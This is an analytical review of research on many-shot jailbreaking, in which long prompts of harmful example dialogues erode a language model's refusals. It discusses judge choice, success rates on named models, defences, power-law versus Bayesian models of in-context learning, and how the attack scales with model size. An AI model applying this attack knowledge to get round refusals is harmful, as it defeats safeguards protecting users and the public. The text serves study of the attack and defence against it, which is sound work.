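The success rates of newer models are hard to compare with the 2023 figures because the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, examined eight attacks on three open models. One class of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for certain keywords, but 2.7% when a language model assessed the responses with more detailed instructions. The number of attempts also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each request with no attack, the stricter judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. A change from 40% in one paper to 10% in another may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the models.

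*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested whether reasoning at length before answering protects models from many-shot attacks. It varied both the length of the attack and the amount of computation the model spent on its answer. On mathematics problems, the success rate for an attack of any fixed length tended towards zero as the model did more computation. The decline wasn't always steady. In some cases the attack failed when the model did very little computation, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and failed again with a lot. The attack's success on such a model therefore depends on the amount of computation as well as the number of shots. This result may not carry over to harmful requests, because a model can check the answer to a mathematics problem by reasoning but has no such check for a decision to refuse.

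Researchers were still developing defences against the attack in 2026. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that its defence substantially reduced the attack's success on both open models and models accessed through an API, which implies that at least some of them were still vulnerable without it.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a 0% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form. Its authors conclude that developers have hardened leading models against such examples, though a different attack in the same paper succeeded. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reached 81% on GPT-4 with twenty shots, a large difference even allowing for the different requests and judges. But the GPT-5.4 test used only a few examples. Claude 2.0 also refused nearly everything at four shots but no longer did at 128,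 so the 0% result doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 resists the attack at any length or just needs more shots.

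## Do ordinary tasks follow the same curve?

On harmless tasks, the NLL of the correct answer also falls roughly as a power law in the number of shots. Accuracy is less regular. It often levels off, and on some tasks it drops once the prompt gets long enough.

### Six harmless datasets

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. To check, they measured NLL curves on six public question sets unrelated to harmful requests.

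| Dataset | What the questions test |
|---|---|
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning about a short text |
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common false beliefs |
| Winogrande | Which of two nouns a pronoun refers to |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense |
| CREAK | Whether a claim about a person, place or thing is true |

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports power laws on all six datasets for the base model behind Claude 2.0, in a plot that extends to about 128 shots. Elsewhere, the paper makes the weaker claim that in-context learning follows power laws "on most tasks".

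The result makes a shared mechanism plausible. The base model had no safety training, so the curve isn't unique to a model giving up its refusals. A clearly different curve on the harmless tasks would have counted against the idea. Anil and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related. They add that a shared mechanism could make the attack hard to remove without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples.

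But different causes can produce similar curves. A language model gets better at predicting almost any text as it reads more of that text. Earlier work that Anil and colleagues cite found that the loss on ordinary text (the average NLL per token) falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) also reports a loss that decreases as context accumulates. As with the insults, seeing how a hundred answers are worded would lower the NLL somewhat even if the model learned nothing else from them.

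Anil and colleagues fitted a single formula to models of several sizes at once. It closely matched the results on two harmless tasks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), but it didn't seem to hold for the harmful psychopathy questions.

### Predicting sequences of numbers

The base model may have been trained on some of these public questions and their answers. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) largely avoided this problem by generating new sequences of numbers. In one test, each sequence used four symbols, and a randomly drawn table set the probability of each symbol given the one before it. Llama 2 13B received only the sequence. Because the researchers knew the table, they could compare the model's predicted probabilities with the true ones after every step.

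The gap between the two shrank roughly as a power law in the length of the sequence. The same pattern appeared in several other systems, including the logistic map, a simple equation for population growth that can behave chaotically, and the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection. For the random tables at least, the model seems to be learning rather than recognising something it had memorised, because the tables didn't exist when Meta trained it.

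The exponents aren't comparable with those for jailbreaking, because Liu and colleagues measured the distance between two probability distributions, or the squared error for systems with no randomness, rather than the NLL of an answer. They also counted steps in a series rather than separate worked examples.

Two of Liu and colleagues' curves flattened after about 100 steps. Both came from forms of Brownian motion, a random walk that keeps drifting to new values, whereas the other series settle into a stable pattern. They attribute the plateau to this drift. If they are right, the power law depends on examples that keep coming from the same source. The jailbreaking experiments probably met that condition, because a single model wrote most of the harmful examples.

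Liu and colleagues also tried much simpler methods. For the random tables, one method counted how often each symbol followed each other symbol. For a noisy version of the logistic map, they trained a small neural network from scratch at every sequence length. The losses of these methods fell along curves similar to the language model's. A table of counts has almost nothing in common with the internal workings of a language model, so a power law alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produces it.

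### From likelihood to correct answers

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics, science questions and other tasks beyond classification. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, say this work found that performance generally improved with more examples. But *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that the largest number of examples may not give the best result.

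*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, by Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, mainly concerns classification, in which a model assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. A version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token window gained an average of 36.8 percentage points in accuracy when given 1,000 examples instead of 10, and 50.8 points on the dataset where it improved most.

The choice of examples mattered less as their number grew. On Banking-77, a set of bank customers' questions, using the examples most similar to the final question scored 51.5 points higher than using random ones when the prompt had room for one example, but only 4.9 points higher when it had room for 1,500. The order of the examples usually mattered less too. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 examples by category lowered the score of another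 version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points.

Bertsch and colleagues then restricted the model's attention, which is how it uses earlier tokens when processing each new one. Each example could attend only to its own block of neighbouring examples, the two blocks before it and the first block, while the final question could attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the performance with unrestricted attention, but blocks of fewer than ten brought performance close to zero.

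The model therefore gains little from comparing distant examples with each other. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model can look up relevant examples when it reaches the final question, not because it works out a better general rule.

Many-shot jailbreaking may not fit this account. Anil and colleagues found that, for deception requests, varied examples from other topics worked about as well as examples about deception. Looking up the closest match can't easily explain that, unless any harmful request that the assistant answered counts as a match.

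Zou and colleagues tested how much different tasks depend on examples similar to the final question. They removed the 10% of examples most similar to it, then put them back and removed the 10% least similar. In classification, removing the most similar examples lowered scores more than removing the least similar. In mathematics, summarisation and most other reasoning tasks, the choice made little difference.

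They take this to mean that a model has to learn from all the examples in such tasks. It could also mean that the model makes little use of the examples. On some of these tasks, new examples helped only slightly more than copies of old ones.

The resulting benchmark, ManyICLBench, has five tasks that a model can do by finding similar examples in the prompt and 11 that are meant to require all the examples. Zou and colleagues tested 12 models with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The longest prompts could hold about 220 news articles with summaries, or more than 7,000 short user queries. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the models.

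| Model | Examples needed | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Similar | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | All | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Similar | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | All | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
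| Mistral Nemo | Similar | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | All | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

On tasks where similar examples are enough, the strong models performed well up to 64,000 tokens. Part of the gain comes from seeing more categories, since one of the datasets has about 150 and a short prompt can't show them all. On the tasks meant to require all the examples, even the best models improved only slightly, and many models' performance had dropped significantly by 16,000 tokens.

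Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large both scored far lower with 128,000 tokens than with 1,000, so extra examples ceasing to help can't be the whole explanation. At 128,000 tokens, Llama often got stuck in repetitive loops on mathematics problems. In one case it answered 42 to a calculation it had correctly answered as 36 in shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that Meta had fine-tuned Llama on too little very long text. Their method may also have contributed, since they ran compressed versions of the largest models and repeated examples when a dataset ran out.

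Bertsch and colleagues saw no comparable drop. But they mostly tested classification, used prompts of up to 80,000 tokens, and in their main experiments allowed the models to answer only with a valid category.

### Why accuracy can stall while the NLL falls

Accuracy can even fall while the NLL improves. Take three invented yes/no questions and the probability that a model gives to the correct answer:

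| | 10 shots | 100 shots | 1,000 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Question 2 | 55% | 70% | 48% |
| Question 3 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| **Average NLL** | 1.37 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| **Accuracy** | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Between 10 and 100 shots, every correct answer becomes more likely, but none crosses 50%, so accuracy stays the same. Between 100 and 1,000 shots, the probability of the correct answer to question 2 falls just below 50%, so accuracy halves. The average NLL still falls, because the correct answer to question 3 becomes much more likely.

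The two measures can differ more when the model must write out its reasoning. Most of a prepared solution may be routine wording, while the result depends on only a few tokens. For example, a solution might have 95 routine tokens and five decisive ones, where getting any of the five wrong ruins the answer.

| | Few shots | Many shots |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each routine token | 90% | 95% |
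| Probability of each decisive token | 80% | 75% |
| **NLL of the whole solution** | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| **Chance that all five decisive tokens are right** | 33% | 24% |

The NLL falls by more than 40% because the model has learned how solutions are usually laid out, although it has become worse at the mathematics. Also, the model reads the correct earlier steps of a prepared solution when researchers compute the NLL, but has to build on any mistakes it has already made when it writes its own solution.

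Accuracy can also stay flat while a model improves. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from a dataset with about 150 categories, this time without restricting the output. Accuracy soon levelled off, but the models invented fewer and fewer nonexistent categories as the number of examples grew. Presumably, some of their answers had changed from invalid categories to valid but wrong ones.

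### Tests on later models

*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) repeated the reasoning tests of Agarwal and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, average accuracy rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. The researchers chose these eight because they were the only tasks that gained more than one percentage point from the extra examples in a trial run, so the average overstates the benefit for reasoning in general.

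On two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, GPT-4.1 did no better with hundreds of examples than with eight, and overall it did worse. More of its answers were in the wrong format, which Honda and colleagues think explains part of the decline. They also tested a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google had withdrawn the one that Agarwal and colleagues used. Its accuracy on one mathematics set fell from 86.3% with eight examples to 82.3% with 400, a difference of only about four problems in a test of 100. Its accuracy on the other two sets barely changed.

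Honda and colleagues suggest that strong models already know the mathematics and science these questions require, so a few examples are enough to show what the task is. Even where many examples did help, a short summary could provide much of the same benefit. The researchers had GPT-4.1 condense the examples into a written "cheat sheet". With this summary and two examples, the model reached 90.0% on the eight puzzle tasks, using about 2,000 tokens instead of 42,000.

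The summary consistently did worse than the full set of examples on one task, in which the model must answer "ambiguous" if a sentence doesn't make clear whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-4.1 often relied on common sense and picked someone instead. Honda and colleagues speculate that a model has trouble turning examples into a rule that contradicts its common sense. This is only one task, but it resembles the jailbreak, in which examples also override a tendency from training.

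In more recent work, extra examples sometimes reduced performance. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that performance on reasoning problems improved at first as the prompt grew, then fell below the level reached with no examples. The paper concludes that prompt length alone is enough to cause the decline.

*CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning new material from the prompt, shows a similar trend. Every model did worse as the context grew. Even GPT-5.1, the most robust on long contexts, solved only 16.2% of tasks at 32,000 tokens or more. But longer material is also harder to learn, and the test doesn't use hundreds of worked examples, so it is only indirect evidence about many-shot learning.

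Worked reasoning also fills a context window quickly. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports an average of about 6,100 tokens of reasoning per example from AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, so a million-token window would hold only about 160 examples. The paper's method uses a single example per question, partly because very long contexts risk making the reasoning worse.

A model's training can determine whether it benefits from more examples. *LiFT* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning Qwen-14B. After ordinary instruction tuning, the model's score on Reddit data peaked at 0.17 with one example and fell to 0.06–0.07 with five to nine. After training designed to improve learning from examples, the score rose from 0.26 with no examples to 0.38–0.39 with several. The prompts were only few-shot, but the first result shows that extra examples can hurt long before the context window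 is full.

Anil and colleagues counted any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so a loss of accuracy in long prompts wouldn't necessarily lower the success rates they measured for harmful requests. A model that reasons badly after 100,000 tokens may still comply, even if its answers are less useful to an attacker.

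## Why would a power law arise, and is it really one?

Power laws fit the measured curves well, but several other formulas fit about equally well. The cause is also unsettled. A curve of this shape could come from averaging inside the model, from the model updating its estimate of what the assistant in the prompt is like, or from averaging results over many different questions.

### Averaging the shots inside the model

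Anil and colleagues derive a power law from a very simplified picture of a language model. It builds on earlier findings, from prompts with about ten shots, that a model condenses the task into a single internal vector, a list of numbers that its later computations use. In the simplified picture, a prompt of word pairs such as "bread → pain" passes through three stages:

1. The early layers gather the information in each shot at its last token, which here is "pain".
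2. In a middle layer, a single attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones) reads the last token of every shot. It gives all of them equal weight and writes their average at the arrow after "apple".
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the final question and produce the answer. They get no other information about the shots.

If vᵢ is the vector the head reads from shot i, the average after n shots is

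hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each vector reflects both the task, translating into French, and the peculiarities of one word pair. With more shots, the peculiarities tend to cancel, and hₙ approaches v, the mean over all possible shots. As with any average of independent random draws, the typical error shrinks as 1/√n, so using a hundred times as many shots reduces the error to a tenth.

That might suggest an exponent of ½. But researchers average the NLL over many random prompts, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel. To see this, treat the vector as a single number that varies from shot to shot with variance σ², and write L(h) for the NLL when the head supplies the value h. Close to v,

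L(hₙ) ≈ L(v) + L′(v)·(hₙ − v) + ½·L″(v)·(hₙ − v)²

The middle term averages to zero, because hₙ is on average equal to v. The last term doesn't cancel, because a square is never negative. Its average is σ²/n times a constant, which gives

average NLL ≈ L(v) + L″(v)·σ² / (2n)

This is a power law with a floor of L(v) and an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues do the calculation for the probability of a successful attack and note that the NLL has the same exponent if the limiting probability isn't zero.

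But an exponent of 1 puts most of the learning in the first few shots. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer equal the average of random draws, one per shot, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The NLL is then about 0.148 at ten shots and 0.129 at 100, and it approaches 0.127 with more shots. The probability of the harmful answer rises from 86% to 88% and levels off. Claude 2.0, by contrast, refused nearly all deceptive requests at eight shots and complied with most of them at 205.

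Anil and colleagues mention another possible source of a 1/n curve, and it fits this late rise better. Every text begins with a marker, and attention heads always give it some weight. If the marker gets m times as much attention as one shot, its share of the attention with n shots is m/(n + m), which shrinks as 1/n once n is much larger than m. With m = 100, ten shots together receive 9% of the attention, 100 receive 50% and 1,000 receive 91%. Such a model would barely react to a short attack but would eventually follow a long one.

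Both versions still end in an exponent of 1 for every task, but the measured slopes vary widely. For the insults, the same two points gave exponents from 0.06 to 0.4, depending on the assumed floor. On the psychopathy questions, the NLLs of the five models ranged from about 10 down to about 0.0001. A single curve that fell through this whole range between one and 256 shots would have an average exponent of about 2.1.

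The marker could explain slopes below 1, because the slope steepens gradually from 0 to 1 as the shots receive more of the attention. Slopes above 1 could appear while the average is still far from v, where the approximation doesn't hold. But if the picture allows all of these slopes, it no longer predicts any particular one.

A real model also has many attention heads in many layers, and the vectors for later shots can draw on earlier shots, so the vectors aren't independent. Anil and colleagues left tests of the mechanism to future work. Their derivation makes a power law unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the exponents they measured.

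### Revising a belief about the assistant

Arora and colleagues instead start from the idea that the model works out from the shots which kind of text it is reading. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible explanation, then raises the probability of those that predicted the new evidence well and lowers the others.

In the simplest version for jailbreaking, the assistant in the prompt either complies with harmful requests or refuses them. Three numbers describe the starting point:

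- ρ is the task prior, the probability of a complying assistant before any shots.
- P₊ is the probability of the harmful answer in a shot if the assistant complies.
- P₋ is the probability of the same answer if the assistant refuses.

By Bayes' theorem, each shot multiplies the odds in favour of a complying assistant by P₊/P₋. After n shots, the odds are

odds = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (P₊/P₋)ⁿ

The posterior, or updated probability of a complying assistant, is w = odds/(1 + odds). The predicted probability of the next harmful answer is a weighted average of the two cases:

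P(next answer) = w·P₊ + (1 − w)·P₋

Substituting w turns this into a single fraction:

P(next answer) = [ρ·P₊ⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)·P₋ⁿ⁺¹] / [ρ·P₊ⁿ + (1 − ρ)·P₋ⁿ]

The derivation assumes all shots are identical. Real examples consist of many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues add an efficiency coefficient. They call it K, but this report calls it s, for the strength of a shot, to avoid confusion with the floor. In the formula, s·n replaces n. At s = 0.1, ten shots count as one full update.

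The table uses the invented values ρ = 0.001, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.01 and s = 0.1. The floor is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

| Shots | Posterior for a complying assistant | Probability of the harmful answer | NLL | Distance to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.52 | 4.41 |
| 8 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.18 | 3.08 |
| 16 | 57% | 52% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 99.94% | 89.95% | 0.106 | 0.00055 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 90% | 0.105 | 0.0000000003 |

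This isn't a power law. Doubling the shots from 16 to 32 divides the distance to the floor by about 1,000, and doubling them again divides it by nearly two million. The reason is that once w is close to 1, the remaining doubt is approximately

1 − w ≈ (1 − ρ)/ρ × (P₋/P₊)ˢⁿ

This decay is exponential, and it stays exponential with more behaviours as long as the list is fixed and finite. The behaviour that best predicts the shots ends up with nearly all the probability, and the probability of the second-best falls exponentially as shots are added.

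The two formulas also disagree about how much protection a low starting probability gives. In the Bayesian version, the posterior reaches 50% after

n = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (s·ln(P₊/P₋))

shots, which is about 15 with the values above. Making a complying assistant ten times less plausible at the start adds only about five shots. In the power law, by contrast, doubling the intercept C multiplies the number of shots needed, so the same change costs the attacker far more in a long attack than in a short one.

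In the Bayesian version too, enough shots can overcome any prior above zero. Anil and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which shows that if a model performs Bayesian inference over its prompt, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

The exponential decay comes from the short list of behaviours, though, not from Bayes' theorem itself. Suppose the learner instead starts by treating every compliance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n shots that all show compliance, it gives compliance with the next request a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of a refusal is then 1/(n + 2), and the NLL of compliance is close to 1/n for large n. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, as in the attention model.

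If the learner's prior favours assistants that usually refuse, the probability of compliance after n shots can instead be (n + 1)/(n + 100). That is 1% with no shots and 50% with 98, and the chance of a refusal still falls as 1/n when n is large. A Bayesian learner can therefore produce either kind of curve, depending on whether it chooses between a few distinct behaviours or estimates a quantity on a continuous scale.

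### Averaging over different questions

The power law could also come from averaging over many questions, as it does in the experiments with repeated attempts. Suppose the NLL of each harmful answer approaches its floor exponentially at its own rate λ, so that its distance to the floor after n shots is e^(−λn). Answers with high rates soon get close to their floors. The average distance then depends more and more on the answers with low rates, so it falls increasingly slowly compared with an exponential.

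A few different rates are enough to produce what looks like a power law. In the invented example below, 69% of the questions have a rate of 1, 22% have a rate of 0.1, 7% have a rate of 0.01 and 2% have a rate of 0.001.

| Shots | Average distance to the floor | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | – |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.056 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.021 | 0.71 |
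| 1,024 | 0.0072 | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 0.00033 | 2.2 |

Up to 64 shots, these points look like a power law with an exponent of about 0.55. Extending that line to 4,096 shots would give an average distance of 0.0057, about 17 times the true value. By then only the slowest 2% of the questions affect the average, so it falls exponentially, as they do. A power law fitted to short attack prompts would therefore underestimate the effect of very long ones.

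With a continuous spread of rates, the power law can last indefinitely. If the density of rates near zero is proportional to λ^(b−1), the average for large n is proportional to

∫ λ^(b−1)·e^(−λn) dλ = Γ(b)·n^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. The exponent of the average is therefore b. If rates near zero are as common as slightly higher ones, b is 1. If they are more common, b is below 1 and the average falls more slowly.

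Schaeffer and colleagues developed this mathematics for repeated attempts at the same request, where the success probability p of a single attempt takes the place of λ. They proved that a density that scales as p^(b−1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b. Under mild assumptions, a power law in the average also implies that the density has this form.

Extending the result from attempts to shots is an inference that requires each question's NLL to fall exponentially as shots are added, as it would in the two-behaviour model. Anil and colleagues report averages over questions, which can't confirm this the way a separate curve for each question could.

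If the inference is right, the exponent depends on the questions as well as the model, so a different selection of harmful requests could give the same model a different exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear in benchmarks partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, with few questions that are much too easy or much too hard. They also suggest that researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern.

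Anil and colleagues found similar exponents for all four categories of policy-violating requests, although the topics had little in common. This seems to count against this explanation, which would require the spread of rates to be similar in each category. But these answers are long and all come from one model, so the similarity may only reflect how Claude 2.0 picks up their style.

Two papers also question whether the exponent for repeated attempts is fixed. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that success can switch from power-law to exponential growth when the prompt contains adversarial text. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, and that the reported switch may only reflect the limited number of requests in the test set. The invented example above shows the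 same effect, since its exponential phase begins when only the slowest group is left.

### Comparing the formulas

The bounded version of the power law, which stays finite at zero shots, is

NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

where n_c is the additional parameter. At zero shots the NLL is C + K. While n is well below n_c the curve is almost flat, and once n is well above n_c it behaves like an ordinary power law. With α = 1, the formula describes the shrinking share of attention on the opening marker, and also the chance of a refusal for a learner who considers every possible rate of compliance.

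Anil and colleagues fitted it to the psychopathy results of several models from a family older than Claude 2.0, and the fit was close even with few shots. They acknowledge that it may fit better simply because it has an extra parameter.

Arora and colleagues compared both versions with their Bayesian formula and with a logistic curve in the logarithm of n:

NLL(n) = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

The logistic curve also starts flat and ends as a power law. Of the four formulas, only the Bayesian one approaches its limit exponentially.

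For their controlled tests, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols, generated by five random processes with different statistical patterns. Each prompt contained a series of short samples from one process, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted the last symbol of each sample. The averages cover models with three to 16 layers, because those with one or two didn't learn from the samples in the prompt.

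They also tested seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with one billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were two sets of reasoning questions, three personality tests and a new set of harmful requests. For the harmful requests, every compliant answer began with the same fixed phrase, and they measured only the probability of that phrase. This largely removes the effect of an answer's wording.

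The table gives the typical size of the errors in probability, divided by the average probability. An error of 0.05 means the formula was typically off by 5% of the average probability.

| Formula | Synthetic data, fitted to the whole curve | Synthetic data, predicted from the first 5% | Real models, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
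| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The four formulas fit the whole curve about equally well, and on the real models most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did best only when predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. That test is the most relevant one for forecasting the effect of long prompts from short ones, but it supports the formula less than it appears to.

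The Bayesian formula's advantage disappears with slightly more data. When the researchers used the first 10% of each curve, the ordinary power law did better in the models with eight, 12 and 16 layers, and the Bayesian formula did better in the two smaller ones. The average error across the five models was 0.042 for the power law and 0.044 for the Bayesian formula.

The first 5% is also very little data. These models had a context window of 1,024 tokens, enough for roughly 90 to 250 examples depending on their length, so the formulas had to predict the rest from the first 5 to 13. With so few points, an extra parameter easily fits noise, which may be why the bounded power law did worst.

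The synthetic data also suit the Bayesian formula, because the sequences came from a fixed list of five processes, as the formula's derivation assumes. Nobody knows whether a model trained on ordinary text distinguishes between a short list of assistants in the same way.

The averages for the real models hide large differences between tasks. On harmful requests, the errors ranged from about 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to more than 1.2 for Gemma 2B. Every formula's predictions for Gemma 2B on this task were typically off by more than the average probability, and the task accounts for about 70% of the model's overall average error. On the personality tests, the Bayesian formula had a lower error than the power law on Llama 3.1 405B but a higher one on Gemma 7B.

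Arora and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attention model of Anil and colleagues can't describe the real mechanism. They argue that it predicts only an ordinary power law, while formulas with a finite value at zero shots fit real models better. This conclusion is stronger than their results support, since most of the differences in fit weren't significant. The 1/n result is also an approximation for large n, so we can infer little from it about the start of the curve, and the version of the attention model with an opening marker has a finite value at zero shots.

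### Why the measured range can't settle it

Most of the jailbreaking curves run from one shot to somewhere between 30 and 256, or about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. Over that range, power laws with very different exponents and floors can look almost the same. In the earlier example, the NLL of a long answer falls from 140 at one shot to 120 at 16, and all three power laws below match both points exactly.

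| Shots | K = 0, α = 0.06 | K = 100, α = 0.25 | K = 110, α = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 129.6 | 128.3 | 127.3 |
| 16 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 256 | 102.9 | 110.0 | 113.3 |
| 4,096 | 88.2 | 105.0 | 111.1 |

At four shots, the three curves differ by at most 2.3, or less than 2%. If the NLLs of individual answers had a standard deviation of 50, an average over 500 answers would have a standard error of 2.2, about as large as that difference. Reusing mostly the same answers at every number of shots reduced this noise, but without error bars it is hard to judge how small a bend could be detected in the data.

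The curves separate only in much longer prompts. At 4,096 shots, the first still has a long way to fall, while the third has almost reached its floor. A floor becomes visible only once the NLL has moved noticeably closer to it, which takes many shots when the exponent is low. Halving the distance to the floor takes 16 times as many shots at α = 0.25 and about 100,000 times as many at α = 0.06. Adding n_c to the formula makes the problem worse, because a late start and a low exponent can both produce a shallow slope.

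The one-word answers to the psychopathy questions avoid much of this difficulty. Their NLL fell close to zero, so any positive floor must be small, and the curves of all five models eventually became straight on the log-log plot. Under the two-behaviour Bayesian model, the curves would have become steeper with every doubling of the number of shots.

These questions therefore provide the best evidence for a real power law. Even here, the straight part covers only the later shots, and each point averages many questions. A mixture of exponential curves could still produce that straight part.

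### Do models learn like Bayesians?

Arora and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with language models being Bayesian learners, and they say that other formulas fit equally well. Their best evidence comes from the synthetic data, where they could compare the fitted numbers with the true ones. The five processes had generated equal amounts of training text, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, though noisy. Longer samples, which contain more information, also gave higher values of s.

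The fitted strengths for a real model are harder to explain. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, s was 1.54 for a set of logic questions but 0.035 for harmful requests, so each harmful shot counted as about one twenty-ninth of a full update. An ideal learner would update much faster on the same evidence. The low value isn't conclusive, because the posterior depends on s only in combination with P₊ and P₋, and P₋ can't be observed directly. If the fitted P₋ is too low, a low s can partly compensate.

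Arora and colleagues cite differing accounts of in-context learning. They list *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta et al., 2025) among the papers that describe it as approximately Bayesian. They list *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective* (Falck et al., 2024) among those that describe a learning method that varies with the task, the model's size and its stage of training.

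The martingale property in that title lets us test, without fitting a curve, whether a model is a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner can't expect its forecast to drift up or down. Suppose it gives the next answer a 30% chance of being harmful. It will raise its forecast for later answers if that one is harmful and lower it if not, but the average of the two revised forecasts, weighted by 30% and 70%, must still be 30%. A model breaks this rule if its forecasts drift systematically as it adds its own answers to the prompt.

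The order of the examples provides another test. In Arora and colleagues' formula, each shot's evidence multiplies the odds, so the order makes no difference. But Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping the examples by category sharply lowered a model's score. This counts against the simple formula, though not against every Bayesian account, because a learner that doesn't assume a random order could reasonably take long runs of one category as a sign that the next answer belongs to it too.

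A more general problem is that performance can decline in long prompts, whereas in all four formulas the expected answer only becomes more likely as shots accumulate. Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the end of their context window, so they fitted the formulas only to the first 90% of it. The formulas therefore describe how models learn from examples while they can still use their context well, and a forecast for a much longer prompt has to assume that they still can.

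## Do larger models learn faster from examples?

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer shots than smaller ones and had higher exponents. In an older family of Anthropic models, greater size lowered the whole curve on two harmless tasks but left the exponent unchanged. Later work on open models shows no steady trend as models grow, and differences in training can matter as much as size.

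### The Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a separate power law to each. The attack tended to need fewer shots on larger models to reach a given probability of success, and the larger models' NLLs tended to fall faster, with higher exponents. Anil and colleagues therefore expect the attack to work better on larger models unless developers find a remedy that doesn't damage the models' abilities.

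A higher exponent would let an attacker succeed with far fewer shots. If the floor is zero and the exponent doubles, an attack that takes 400 shots on a small model would take 20 on a larger one.

However, the published evidence is limited to a single plot without error bars, which labels the models only "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge". Without parameter counts (the number of weights in each model), nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how quickly the exponent grows with size or extend the trend to later models.

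Anil and colleagues say the pattern holds "on many tasks", but they don't name the task in the plot. The plotted NLLs are roughly between 0.1 and 1, which suggests one-word answers, because insults have NLLs above 100. They refer readers to an appendix for the results on insults, but it covers only the psychopathy questions, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. No published data therefore support the claim about size for long harmful answers.

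### A joint law for shots and size

That appendix describes an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. For TruthfulQA and GSM8K, Anil and colleagues fitted all four sizes at once with the formula

NLL(n, N) = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

where n is the number of shots and N is the number of parameters.

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor, and α_n is the exponent for shots.

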